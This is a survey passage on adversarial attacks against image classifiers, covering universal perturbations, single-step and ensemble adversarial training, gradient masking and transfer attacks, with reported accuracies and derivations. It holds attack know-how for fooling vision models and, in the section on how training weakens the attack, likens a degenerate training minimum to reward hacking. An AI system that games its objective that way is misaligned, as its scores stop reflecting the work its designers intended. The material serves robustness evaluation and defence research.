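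These figures are fooling ratios, which count changed labels rather than errors. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) report accuracy instead in *Universal Adversarial Training*, because the fooling ratio also rises when a perturbation corrects a mistake. They replaced the image-by-image search with gradient steps that raise the average loss over a batch. They capped the loss on each image so that the attack could not score well by driving up the loss on only a few images. After ten passes through the same 5,000 images, the 2016 algorithm cut the accuracy of an Inception-V1 network from 69.7% to 40.7%, and the gradient method cut it to 19.8%.

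The 2016 algorithm also uses data inefficiently. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) reports that with 500 images, the algorithm fooled AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, 49% of the time, while two later methods reached 89% and 94%. The original fooling ratios therefore probably understate how vulnerable undefended networks are.

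Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tried each network's perturbation on the other five, with fooling ratios from 39% to 74%. The perturbation computed on VGG-16 transferred best on average, with a fooling ratio of at least 55% on every other network. Random noise with an ℓ2 length of 2,000 changed about 10% of labels on CaffeNet, one of the six networks. This is only a rough baseline, because an ℓ∞ perturbation of 10 can have an ℓ2 length of nearly 3,900 on a standard ImageNet input.

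### What the boundary's normal vectors have in common

The shortest perturbation that changes an image's label, $r(x)$, meets the decision boundary at a right angle, so its direction gives the boundary's orientation near that image. If these orientations were unrelated across images, no single perturbation could be much better than random noise at changing the labels of many images.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated that random noise needs an ℓ2 length of about 20,000 to change the label of most ImageNet images. Their estimate is $\sqrt{d}\,\|r(x)\|_2$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values and $r(x)$ is the smallest perturbation that changes the label of image $x$. Since $d$ = 150,528, $r(x)$ typically has a length of about 50. A universal perturbation of length 2,000 changed CaffeNet's label for 85% of images. It was about 40 times as long as a typical $r(x)$, but only a tenth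 as long as the noise.

To look for the common structure, they computed $r(x)$ for many images, scaled each vector to length 1 and made these vectors the columns of a matrix:

$$N = \left[\frac{r(x_1)}{\|r(x_1)\|_2} \;\cdots\; \frac{r(x_n)}{\|r(x_n)\|_2}\right]$$

The singular values of $N$ measure how its columns, the normals, spread over perpendicular directions. The square of the largest is the most that any single direction can capture of the columns' total squared length, the square of the next is the most that a second, perpendicular direction can add, and so on. The squares add up to $n$. If all the normals lay along one line, the first singular value would be $\sqrt{n}$ and the rest zero. If the normals were a moderate number of random vectors in a space of very high dimension, they would be almost perpendicular and every singular value would be close to 1.

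The singular values of CaffeNet's matrix of boundary normals fell quickly, whereas those of a matrix of random unit vectors fell slowly. Most of a typical normal therefore lies in a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the input, and a random direction in that subspace is much better aligned with the normals than one in the whole space. If a normal lies entirely within a 100-dimensional subspace, a random vector from the subspace typically has a cosine of about 0.1 with it, compared with 0.0026 for a random vector from the full space. A perturbation of length 2,000 would then move an image about 200 along the normal instead of 5, and the boundary is about 50 away.

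The test roughly confirmed this. A random vector of length 2,000 from the span of the first 100 singular vectors fooled CaffeNet on nearly 38% of images that were not used to compute the subspace. Random noise of the same length fooled it on 10%.

Fast decay of the singular values doesn't guarantee a good universal perturbation, because singular values don't depend on the signs of the normals. In a two-class linear classifier, all normals lie on one line and $N$ has a single nonzero singular value, but the normals of the two classes point in opposite directions, so a perturbation that pushes one class over the boundary pushes the other away from it. The analysis also differs from the estimate by Tramèr and colleagues of about 25 shared dimensions, which counted harmful directions around each image separately.

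### Directions in which the boundary curves

*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) formalises this idea in two theorems. Both measure length in units of the distance from an image to its nearest boundary.

The first theorem assumes that the boundary near each image is flat and that its normals lie in an $m$-dimensional subspace. Some vector $v$ of length at most $\sqrt{em}/\delta$ then fools the classifier on a fraction $1-\delta$ of images, if the attacker can choose between $v$ and $-v$ for each image. With $m = 100$ and $\delta = 0.15$, this upper limit is about 110. On CaffeNet, a length of roughly 40 was enough, even though the attacker couldn't choose the sign. This gap doesn't refute the flat model, because the theorem gives only an upper limit, but it leaves much of the vulnerability unexplained.

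The second theorem uses curvature. A boundary is positively curved in some direction if it bends towards the image, so that an image that moves sideways crosses it. Suppose that, in a flat slice through an image, the region with the correct label is a circle of radius 25 and the image is 1 unit from its edge. If the image moves at right angles to the shortest route to the edge, it leaves the circle after $\sqrt{25^2 - 24^2} = 7$ units, whereas it would never reach a flat boundary by moving that way.

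Now suppose that an $m$-dimensional subspace exists in which, for almost every image, all but a share β of directions have a curvature of at least κ. Then some universal perturbation of length at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}}\;\kappa^{-1} + \kappa^{-1/2}$$

fools the classifier on at least $1-\delta-\beta$ of images, with no choice of sign. For κ = 1/25, $m$ = 100 and δ = 0.15, the length is about 11, a tenth of the limit for flat boundaries.

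To test the assumption, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took LeNet, a small convolutional network, averaged the curvature of its decision boundary over 100 CIFAR-10 images, and kept the directions with the most positive curvature. The boundary was also positively curved in these directions near unseen images. Random vectors from the subspace spanned by these directions fooled the network on nearly 85% of unseen images, at a fifth of the length that random noise needs. The 2016 algorithm did about as well but needed at least 2,000 images. Random vectors from the subspace of normals did worse than both.

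The 85% average fooling ratio is too high for each image to have just one flat boundary nearby. A random draw is as likely to produce $-v$ as $v$, and at most one of the two could cross such a boundary, so the average could not exceed 50%. Most images must therefore have a boundary nearby in both directions. Positive curvature has this effect, but several flat boundaries around each image would have it too.

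The curved directions of LeNet also partly overlapped with those of a second network, which could explain why universal perturbations transfer. However, the main measurements come from one small network, and the evidence for ImageNet is mostly plotted slices through the boundary.

### The perturbation as a feature

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* that a universal perturbation carries a strong feature of its own, and that the photograph underneath acts as background noise to the network. Their explanation does not use curvature.

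One study compared VGG-19's scores for all 1,000 classes when the input was an image, a perturbation, or the sum of the two, using the Pearson correlation. It first checked the measure on pairs of ordinary photographs. When the network gave the sum of two photographs the same label as one of them, that photograph's scores had the higher correlation with the sum's scores 96% of the time. With a universal perturbation aimed at the label "sea lion", the scores for the sum closely followed those for the perturbation and had almost no correlation with those for the image. An untargeted universal perturbation dominated the image less strongly. With a perturbation fitted to the image, the scores for the sum correlated more with those for the image than with those for the perturbation, even though the network got the label wrong.

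If photographs are only background, the attacker's choice of photographs should hardly matter. Zhang and colleagues computed targeted perturbations for GoogLeNet using ImageNet and three unrelated photograph collections. The perturbations from each set made the network assign the target label to 59% to 60% of ImageNet test images. White images and Gaussian noise worked less well, so the background has to resemble real photographs to some extent.

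The feature seems mostly specific to the network it came from. Leaving aside the closely related VGG-16 and VGG-19, "sea lion" perturbations changed 35% to 60% of labels on other networks but produced the label "sea lion" less than 2% of the time. From VGG-19 to VGG-16, they produced it 45% of the time. Liu and colleagues had found the same gap between untargeted and targeted transfer for attacks fitted to each image.

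The geometric and feature accounts overlap. If $v$ adds a strong sea-lion signal to every photograph, then for every photograph the boundary with the sea-lion class lies roughly in the direction of $v$, and the normals are correlated for that reason. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes work by Jetley and colleagues that connects the two, because it found that networks are vulnerable in the same directions that they rely on for accuracy. Several measurements could still show which account fits better:

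- **Reversing the sign.** If positive curvature does the work, $-v$ should fool the network about as often as $v$. If $v$ is a feature, $-v$ takes that feature away and should not produce the same label. LeNet's 85% for random draws favours curvature.
- **Counting the resulting labels.** A feature should send most images to the same label, while curvature only requires that they leave their own. On GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that their untargeted perturbation sent most classes to a few dominant labels, which favours the feature account.
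- **Moving the perturbation sideways.** A feature such as an animal's head should still work a few pixels further along. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, found that targeted universal perturbations kept some of their effect when shifted. Those fitted to one image fell to chance after a shift of more than eight pixels.

These results are compatible, because the evidence for curvature comes mainly from untargeted attacks on a small network, while the best evidence for features comes from targeted attacks on larger ones. Curvature may matter most for moving an image out of its own class, and features for determining which class it moves into.

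A feature can strongly influence a network without being useful for recognising objects. Park and colleagues added targeted perturbations to photographs from ten groups of ImageNet classes, relabelled each photograph with its target class and trained a new network on the results. Any accuracy on ordinary photographs then had to come from the perturbations. Accuracy was 74.5% with perturbations fitted to single images and 23.2% with universal ones, compared with 10% for guessing. Universal perturbations therefore contain less of what researchers call non-robust features, which are patterns that help to predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. They also transferred less well to other networks than perturbations fitted to single images.

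### Training against universal perturbations

An obvious defence is to train on images that contain universal perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed ten for a network called VGG-F and trained it for five more passes on a mixture of clean and perturbed images. A newly computed perturbation then fooled it on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7%. When they repeated the procedure with ten new perturbations, the figure rose to 80.0%. According to their later theory, there is a whole subspace of universal perturbations, which would explain why a network that resists ten of them is still fooled by others.

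Shafahi and colleagues instead updated the perturbation continually during training. Their objective differs from that of Mądry and colleagues in the order of two operations:

$$\max_{\delta \in S}\; \mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

In this formula, δ is a perturbation. The left side uses one perturbation to raise the average loss over all images, while the right side uses a separate perturbation for each image. The inequality always holds because an attacker who can choose a perturbation for each image can choose the same one every time. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) uses this inequality to show that training against per-image attacks also limits the damage from universal ones.

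The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The accuracies under the universal attack come from Shafahi and colleagues. Mądry and colleagues reported the 45.8% for twenty steps of PGD, on what appears to be the same network. The entries marked "at most" follow from the inequality, which holds for both errors and losses.

| Training | Unaltered images | Universal attack | Attack fitted to each image |
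|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% | at most 9.2% |
| Per-image, single-step | 91.4% | 51.0% | at most 51.0% |
| Per-image, seven-step PGD | 87.3% | 86.1% | 45.8% |
| Universal, Adam updates | 94.3% | 91.6% | 2.6% |
| Universal, FGSM updates | 93.5% | 91.8% | 17.2% |

Adversarial training on individual images almost eliminated the universal perturbations, although it was not designed to. Training on universal perturbations did slightly better and kept more accuracy on unaltered images, but it gave little protection against attacks fitted to each image. It also takes little enough compute to use on ImageNet, where it raised a ResNet-101's accuracy under a universal attack with a budget of 10/255 from 7.2% to 74.4%.

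Mummadi and colleagues tried an intermediate method in which small groups of training images share a perturbation. They measured each network's threshold, the smallest ℓ∞ size at which a universal perturbation causes a 75% error rate. On CIFAR-10, an undefended network with 93.3% accuracy had a threshold of 14.9 on the 0-to-255 scale. Training with groups of 64 raised the threshold to 44.1 but lowered accuracy to 90%. Ordinary adversarial training reached a threshold only about 5 lower at the same accuracy. These thresholds are upper limits, because a better attack might succeed with a smaller perturbation.

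In Mummadi and colleagues' experiment on street scenes, the network labelled every pixel, and the attacker tried to make it output one particular false scene. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, training on shared perturbations raised the perturbation size needed for a universal attack from 62.5 to 111.7 but lowered the size needed for a per-image attack from 11 to 5.9. They suggest that a per-image attack can weaken existing edges, while a universal perturbation isn't fitted to any one image's edges and can only add new patterns. Training on shared perturbations would then teach a network to ignore added patterns but leave it vulnerable when existing ones are removed.

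In two recent tests on ImageNet, universal perturbations did poorly against defended networks, but the reason is less clear. In *RobustBlack* (2024), every black-box attack tried, including a universal one, succeeded less than 17% of the time against an adversarially trained ResNet-50 at a budget of 4/255. The universal attack succeeded less than about 40% of the time even on the undefended version. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) computed targeted universal perturbations with CLIP, a public model that matches images to text. These perturbations made a defended network with 78.0% accuracy give the target label 5.9% of the time, compared with 2.6% for the best of four earlier methods. A targeted universal attack has to transfer to another network, work on every image and produce one chosen label, so a low success rate could reflect a failure at any of these.

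### Reading the gap between universal and per-image attacks

When both attacks have full access to the network and use the same ε, the PGD-trained network in the table loses about 1 percentage point of accuracy to the universal attack and about 41 to the per-image attack. Perturbations of this size can still push many images across the decision boundary, but the universal attack found no single perturbation that does so for more than a few of them. In the undefended network, one perturbation removes at least 90% of the accuracy that any attack could remove. Adversarial training thus removed most of the weakness that images share and left weaknesses that vary from image to image.

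This reading depends on a good universal attack. Shafahi and colleagues' undefended network kept 42.6% accuracy when attacked with plain gradient steps, but only 13% to 14% with three other optimisers, so a large gap may mean only that the universal attack was poor. A large gap also doesn't rule out weaknesses that smaller groups of images share. *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* (2021) found that a single universal perturbation often affects some classes more than others, so a network could have a separate weakness for each class and still resist any one perturbation applied to all of them.

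Varying the size of the groups used by Mummadi and colleagues could give a finer measurement. An evaluator could fit one perturbation to each single image, then to each pair, then to each group of four, and so on, always at the same ε. The highest achievable average loss cannot rise as the groups get larger. If it falls sharply from single images to pairs, the weaknesses are particular to each image. If it stays high up to groups of hundreds and falls only when the groups mix classes, the weaknesses are shared within classes.

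If a universal perturbation causes more errors than the per-image attack at the same ε, the per-image attack has missed adversarial examples, just as a white-box attack has when a transfer attack beats it. One universal perturbation cut the accuracy of the network trained on single-step attacks from 91.4% to 51.0%, so any per-image test at the same ε that leaves its accuracy above 51.0% overstates its robustness.

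## An ImageNet defence that failed against attacks from undefended models

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained an ImageNet classifier on single-step attacks as a defence, and inferred that it would resist adversarial examples transferred from other networks. A year later, a group that included Kurakin and Goodfellow found that examples made on other networks fooled the classifier more often than examples made on the classifier itself.

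### The original inference

Kurakin and colleagues used Inception v3, a convolutional network with about 78% accuracy on ImageNet. In each training batch of 32 images, they replaced 16 with adversarial examples computed on the network in its current state. The attack was a variant of FGSM that moves the image towards $y_{LL}$, the label that the network considers least likely:

$$x^{adv} = x - \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{LL}))$$

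The sign is negative because the attack lowers the loss for a wrong label instead of raising it for the right one.

They chose this variant because a network trained on ordinary FGSM examples classified only 76.6% of unaltered images correctly, but 87.0% of FGSM examples at an ℓ∞ budget of 16 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. FGSM uses the true label in a simple, predictable way, so the network can learn to read the label from the perturbation. An attack that raises accuracy is clearly not finding the worst perturbation. The least-likely-label attack removed this symptom.

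At a budget of 16, the defended network correctly classified 73.9% of its own single-step examples, compared with 29.5% for an undefended version. Under a multi-step version of the same attack, accuracy was 1.5% for the defended network and 0.7% for the undefended one.

Kurakin and colleagues thought the multi-step result mattered less against an attacker without access to the network. They had measured conditional transfer rates between four undefended networks, which were 47% to 59% for single-step FGSM examples but only 9% to 15% for multi-step least-likely-label examples. Because the multi-step attacks that broke the defence transferred poorly, and the network seemed to resist the single-step attacks that transferred well, they concluded that it had "indirect robustness" to black-box attacks. However, they had tested its resistance to single-step attacks only with examples computed on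 the network itself.

### The missing test

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) tested the defended network on adversarial examples made with other networks. They also trained a second network, Inception ResNet v2, with the same defence. The table gives error rates under the single-step least-likely-label attack, with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/256, on 10,000 test images except in the last row, which uses the full test set. White-box results are in bold.

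| Source | Target: Inception v3 | Target: defended Inception v3 | Target: Inception ResNet v2 | Target: defended Inception ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| Inception v3 | **69.6%** | 35.6% | 38.0% | 30.3% |
| Defended Inception v3 | 36.4% | **26.6%** | 30.8% | 25.7% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 42.1% | 35.2% | **50.7%** | 30.6% |
| Defended Inception ResNet v2 | 35.1% | 35.9% | 31.9% | **21.4%** |
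| No attack | 22.0% | 22.0% | 19.6% | 19.8% |

The white-box attack was by far the most damaging for each undefended target but the least damaging for each defended one. The relative difference is larger still after subtracting the errors the networks made without an attack. Examples made on the defended Inception v3 itself added 4.6 percentage points to its error rate, while those from Inception v4 added 14.3. For the defended Inception ResNet v2, the figures were 1.6 and 11.2.

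The defence helped a little. Adversarial examples from Inception v4 caused 7.5 points less error on the defended Inception v3 than on the undefended one. In the white-box tests, the improvement had appeared to be 43 points.

Adversarial examples made on the defended networks also transferred poorly. Those from the defended Inception v3 caused a 36.4% error rate on the undefended version, compared with 43.8% for examples from Inception v4. The defended network's perturbations had become weaker, since they should have remained effective against other networks if it had merely learned to recognise them.

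### How training can weaken the attack

Single-step adversarial training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(\theta,\; x+\delta_\theta(x),\; y)\right]$$

where $\delta_\theta(x)$ is the perturbation that the single-step attack computes. The parameters θ appear twice because they determine both how the network classifies the altered image and how the attack alters it. Training can therefore lower this loss by making the network robust, or by changing the gradient so that the attack chooses a harmless perturbation. Tramèr and colleagues call the weak-attack solution a degenerate minimum. They compare it to reward hacking, where a system scores well on its formal objective in a way that its designer did not intend.

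An invented example with one pixel shows how small a change is enough. Suppose the pixel can change by any δ from −1 to 1, and the loss is $3 + 2\delta$. The slope at δ = 0 is positive, so the attack moves to δ = 1, where the loss is 5. Now suppose that training adds a tiny dent around the starting point:

$$L(\delta) = 3 + 2\delta - 2.5\,\delta\, e^{-400\delta^2}$$

The extra term never changes the loss by more than about 0.05, but it changes the slope at δ = 0 from 2 to −0.5. The attack now moves to δ = −1, so the training loss falls from 5 to 1, although the worst loss within the budget is still 5.

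Several measurements suggest that something similar happened to the defended Inception v3. On 1,000 test images, the single-step attack reached on average 7% of the loss that a multi-step attack reached, compared with 19% on the undefended network. The average cosine between the single-step and multi-step perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The average gradient norm was larger in the defended network (0.17) than in the undefended one (0.10), so a nearly flat loss is unlikely to explain why the single-step attack failed. When Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss on planes through test images, it curved sharply close to the image, and the gradient there was a poor guide to the loss further away.

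This weakness develops during training. Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM examples. After 4,000 training iterations, FGSM and PGD raised its loss by similar amounts at a budget of 8/255, but after 60,000 iterations PGD raised it much more than FGSM did. Researchers call a sudden change of this kind catastrophic overfitting.

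### A random first step

If the misleading curvature is confined to the area right around the image, an attack can avoid it by moving a short distance before it computes the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues spent part of the budget, α, on a random step and the rest on a gradient step:

$$x' = x + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(z), \qquad x^{adv} = x' - (\varepsilon - \alpha) \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', y_{LL}))$$

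Here $z$ is a vector of Gaussian noise, and α is half of ε. In the one-pixel example, the random step moves δ to −0.5 or 0.5. The slope at both points is 2, so the attack finishes at δ = 0 or 1, with an average loss of 4 instead of 1. Without the dent, the random step would reduce the average loss from 5 to 4, because it wastes some of the budget.

The random step raised the defended Inception v3's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%, and the defended Inception ResNet v2's from 21.4% to 37.5%. It also raised the undefended Inception v3's from 69.6% to 80.0%, so the loss of ordinary networks is probably less smooth close to the image too. On the defended Inception v3, the randomised attack beat one that took two gradient steps (58.3%), so a random first step was more useful there than one along the network's own gradient. On the defended Inception ResNet v2, two gradient steps did slightly better.

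Training on the randomised attack did not solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network this way, and it classified over 90% of the randomised examples correctly, but only 18.0% of those made with twenty steps of PGD.

### Learned and designed gradient masking

The defended Inception v3 is a case of gradient masking. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes another, in which a nearest-neighbour classifier replaces the neural network. An attacker can't follow the gradient of such a classifier, but examples computed on a smooth substitute often still fool it. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) also uses the term for gradients that are too small or too noisy. It found that masking makes CLEVER, a method that estimates robustness without running an attack, overestimate the size of the perturbation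 needed to fool a classifier.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, distinguish masking that a network learns, as in this case, from masking caused by a defence's design. The second kind can result from operations that have no derivative, from randomising the input or the network, or from chaining so many computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes. The paper examines nine defences accepted at a 2018 machine-learning conference that claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on the second kind of masking, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially.

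Gradient masking can stop one attack without stopping another. The defended Inception v3 had misleading gradients close to each image, but the multi-step attack moved beyond that region and reduced the model's accuracy to 1.5%. In *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, Carlini (2018) says that such a network learns to point its gradient the wrong way locally and changes nothing globally. The claim that nothing changes globally is a slight exaggeration, since the defence did reduce errors on transferred examples by a few percentage points.

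Masking can also distort measurements that rely on the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues used the gradient to search for perpendicular adversarial directions around each image, as in the earlier work on shared directions. With perturbation budgets of 10 or more on the 0-to-255 scale, they found no such directions for about 80% of images on the defended Inception v3, and at least 90 directions for most of the others. The search may have found none because the gradient was misleading, rather than because no adversarial examples exist.

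### What a stronger transfer attack proves

Let $L^*(x)$ be the highest loss that any perturbation in the allowed set $S$ can produce for an image $x$ with label $y$. Suppose that a white-box attack finds $\delta_w$, and that an attack on another network finds $\delta_t$. Both are in $S$, so neither can produce a loss above $L^*(x)$. If the transferred perturbation produces the higher loss, then

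$$L(\theta, x+\delta_w, y) \;<\; L(\theta, x+\delta_t, y) \;\le\; L^*(x)$$

The white-box attack therefore fell short of the maximum loss by at least the difference between the two losses. The proof holds however $\delta_t$ was found, even if it is random noise or a universal perturbation. Both losses must be measured on the same target and images, under the same norm and budget. If the target is randomised, the evaluator must also rule out chance as the cause of the higher loss.

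The white-box attack on the defended Inception v3 suggested a robust accuracy of 73.4%, but adversarial examples from Inception v4 showed that it could be no higher than 63.7%. The randomised attack gave an upper limit of 35.2%, and an earlier multi-step attack by Kurakin and colleagues gave one of 1.5%. The transferred examples therefore showed that the single-step white-box evaluation overestimated robust accuracy, but they revealed only a small part of the error.

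The comparison can also show that an improved attack is still too weak. One defended MNIST network misclassified 3.7% of the FGSM examples made using the network itself, 17.1% when a random first step was added, and 29.3% of the FGSM examples made using another network. The random step strengthened the white-box attack but still left it well short of the maximum.

### Why the reverse does not follow

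A white-box attack that beats every transfer attack may still be far from the maximum, because all the attacks may be weak. The result therefore gives no upper limit on $L^*(x)$.

Examples from the randomised attack transferred poorly. They caused an error rate of at most 34.0% on the defended Inception v3 when computed on another network, compared with 64.8% when computed on the defended network itself. An evaluator who had run only this attack would have seen the expected pattern for every target, with white-box examples causing more errors than transferred ones. Yet the defended Inception v3 still classified about 35% of these white-box examples correctly, compared with 1.5% under the multi-step attack.

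Vivek and Babu ran a broader test. They trained networks on FGSM examples from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, then attacked each network with FGSM examples made from the network itself, examples from two undefended networks, and PGD. The table gives accuracies under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for the other two datasets. The transfer column gives the lowest accuracy across four transfer attacks.

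| Dataset | Unaltered images | White-box FGSM | Strongest transfer attack | White-box PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 85.9% | 88.2% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.0% | 98.5% | 76.4% | 0.01% |
| ImageNet subset | 77.1% | 40.5% | 72.5% | 2.8% |

All three networks were almost defenceless against PGD, but comparing white-box and transfer attacks gives a warning only for CIFAR-10. On the ImageNet subset, the white-box FGSM attack did far more damage than any transfer attack, so the comparison gave no sign of this weakness. The CIFAR-10 network was also more accurate on FGSM examples than on unaltered images, as in label leaking, so its white-box result was suspicious even without a transfer test.

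### Weak attacks and masked gradients

When a transfer attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack, the cause may be a poor white-box attack rather than gradient masking. The evaluator may have used too few steps, a bad step size or an unsuitable loss, or made a programming mistake. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to check that the success rate no longer rises, and trying at least ten random starting points. They also recommend running the attack on a similar undefended network, because if it fails there too, the defence is probably not the cause.

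The single-step attack had worked well on the undefended Inception v3, so a programming mistake is unlikely. The low cosine, the larger gradients and the plots of the loss are more direct evidence of masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes another sign, a large gap between accuracy under single-step attacks and accuracy under stronger ones. Kurakin and colleagues' defended network already had such a gap, with 73.9% accuracy under a single-step attack and 1.5% under a many-step one. But the accuracy of their undefended network also fell, from 29.5% to 0.7%, so a gap alone does not prove that a defence has masked the gradients.

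Attacks that use no gradients offer another check. Carlini and colleagues regard it as strong evidence of gradient masking if these attacks beat gradient-based ones, although randomised defences can defeat many gradient-free attacks too. An evaluator can also use the other network to improve the white-box attack. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) steers the attack with gradients from a similar network that does not mask them. A simpler option is to start PGD from the transferred example and keep the most damaging point it visits. The result is then at least as strong as the transfer attack, although it may not be the strongest possible.

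### Combining attacks image by image

Average error rates can hide a failure of the white-box attack. Suppose a network classifies 100 images correctly, a white-box attack fools it on 40 of them, and a transfer attack fools it on 30. These averages look normal because the white-box attack succeeds more often. But if the white-box attack failed on 12 of the 30 images that the transfer attack got wrong, it missed adversarial examples for those 12. Robust accuracy is then at most 48%, not the 60% implied by the white-box attack alone.

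Let $c_a(x)$ be 1 if the network still classifies image $x$ correctly under attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. For $n$ images,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_x \min_a c_a(x) \;\le\; \min_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_x c_a(x)$$

On the left side, an image counts as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly under every attack, while the right side is the accuracy under the most successful attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the left side. They also advise evaluators to look at the images on which only the black-box attack succeeded, because something those images have in common may show why the white-box attack failed.

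Tramèr and colleagues reported each attack's error rate separately. If an image counted as an error whenever the defended Inception v3 misclassified either the adversarial example made from that model itself or the one made from Inception v4, the error rate would have been between 36.3% and about 41%, depending on how many images both attacks caused the model to misclassify. This range assumes that neither attack corrected a mistake the model already made on the original image.

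### Ensemble adversarial training

Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, which reduces a network's influence over its own training examples by taking some adversarial examples from other networks that are already trained and kept fixed. For each batch, the method randomly chooses either the current network or one of the fixed networks to generate the examples. The network can learn to weaken the examples generated from itself but not those from the fixed networks, so it has to learn to classify those correctly.

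They tested the trained models with 20 transfer attacks from three networks that they had not used in training. The table gives error rates at a perturbation size of 16/256. The last column shows the highest error rate that any single attack caused.

| Target and training | No attack | White-box single-step | Strongest transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, original defence | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
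| Inception v3, two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, original defence | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, two fixed networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

The new method reduced transfer errors in both architectures. White-box errors rose, partly because the networks were trained on fewer of their own adversarial examples and partly because the attack had become somewhat more effective again. With three fixed networks, the single-step attack on Inception v3 reached 18% of the multi-step loss, almost the same as on the undefended network. This attack also caused more errors than any transfer attack, so the network passed the comparison that the original defence had failed. The network was still not robust. Tramèr and colleagues found that the randomised and multi-step white-box attacks succeeded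 about as often against the ensemble-trained networks as against the original defence.

"Ensemble Adversarial Training: Attacks and Defenses" claimed robustness only to transfer attacks. Its theorem bounds the error under a new attack if the network resists the training attacks and the new attack is not much stronger than them on average. Nobody can check that condition for an attack that does not exist yet. In the first round of a 2017 competition, where other teams submitted attacks without access to the network, the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 came first of 70 defences with an average accuracy of 95.3%. The test images were easy, since its accuracy on the unaltered ones was 97.9%. A high average could also hide low accuracy against particular attacks. The defence that won the final round also averaged 95.3%, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% under some attacks.

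*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) soon introduced a stronger transfer attack, which cut the ensemble-trained Inception v3's accuracy from 66.6% to 47.1%. The attack computed its examples on a network trained with multi-step attacks and an extra penalty for giving different outputs to an image and its altered version. Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% white-box accuracy for this source network, but *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) later found that it was not robust either, with 0.1% accuracy at the same budget of 16/255. Tramèr and colleagues revised the abstract of *Ensemble Adversarial Training* to acknowledge that later transfer attacks had reduced their networks' accuracy.

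The ensemble-trained networks had almost no robustness in white-box tests. Kannan and colleagues listed their accuracy on ImageNet as 1.3%. Vivek and Babu trained new versions, whose accuracy under PGD was 0.9% to 7.1% on CIFAR-10 and about 3% on their ImageNet subset. One of the CIFAR-10 networks kept at least 84.2% accuracy under four transfer attacks, compared with 82.7% for a PGD-trained network. Under white-box PGD, the ensemble-trained network's accuracy was 3.7%, compared with 47.9% for the PGD-trained network.

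## Attacks made on earlier training checkpoints

Anyone training a network can easily save its checkpoints and use each one as the source of a transfer attack on the finished network. Attacks from checkpoints saved in the last few epochs (passes through the training data) show how quickly the decision boundary is moving. Attacks from much older checkpoints can reveal adversarial examples that the defended network's own gradients no longer help to find.

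### Neighbouring checkpoints

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, took an adversarially trained network $T$ and its checkpoints from the three preceding epochs. They also trained three networks that differed from $T$ only in their random seeds. All the training used ten-step PGD. They then computed twenty-step PGD examples on each of the six sources, gave them to $T$, and measured transfer in two ways:

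$$\frac{\text{number of examples } T \text{ gets wrong}}{\text{number the source gets wrong}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\text{loss on } T}{\text{loss on the source}}$$

The paper's wording puts the source in the numerator, but a higher value would then mean weaker transfer, so the version above is almost certainly what was intended. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the two ratios were above 0.93 for all three neighbouring epochs and lower for the networks trained from other seeds.

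The error ratio differs from the conditional transfer rate because it includes images that both networks get wrong without an attack. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way misclassified 12.5% of unaltered images and 52.9% of attacked ones, so the ratio would be about 0.24 even if no attack transferred. If those figures also hold for $T$ and its neighbours, a ratio of 0.93 means about 91% of the errors added by the attack transferred.

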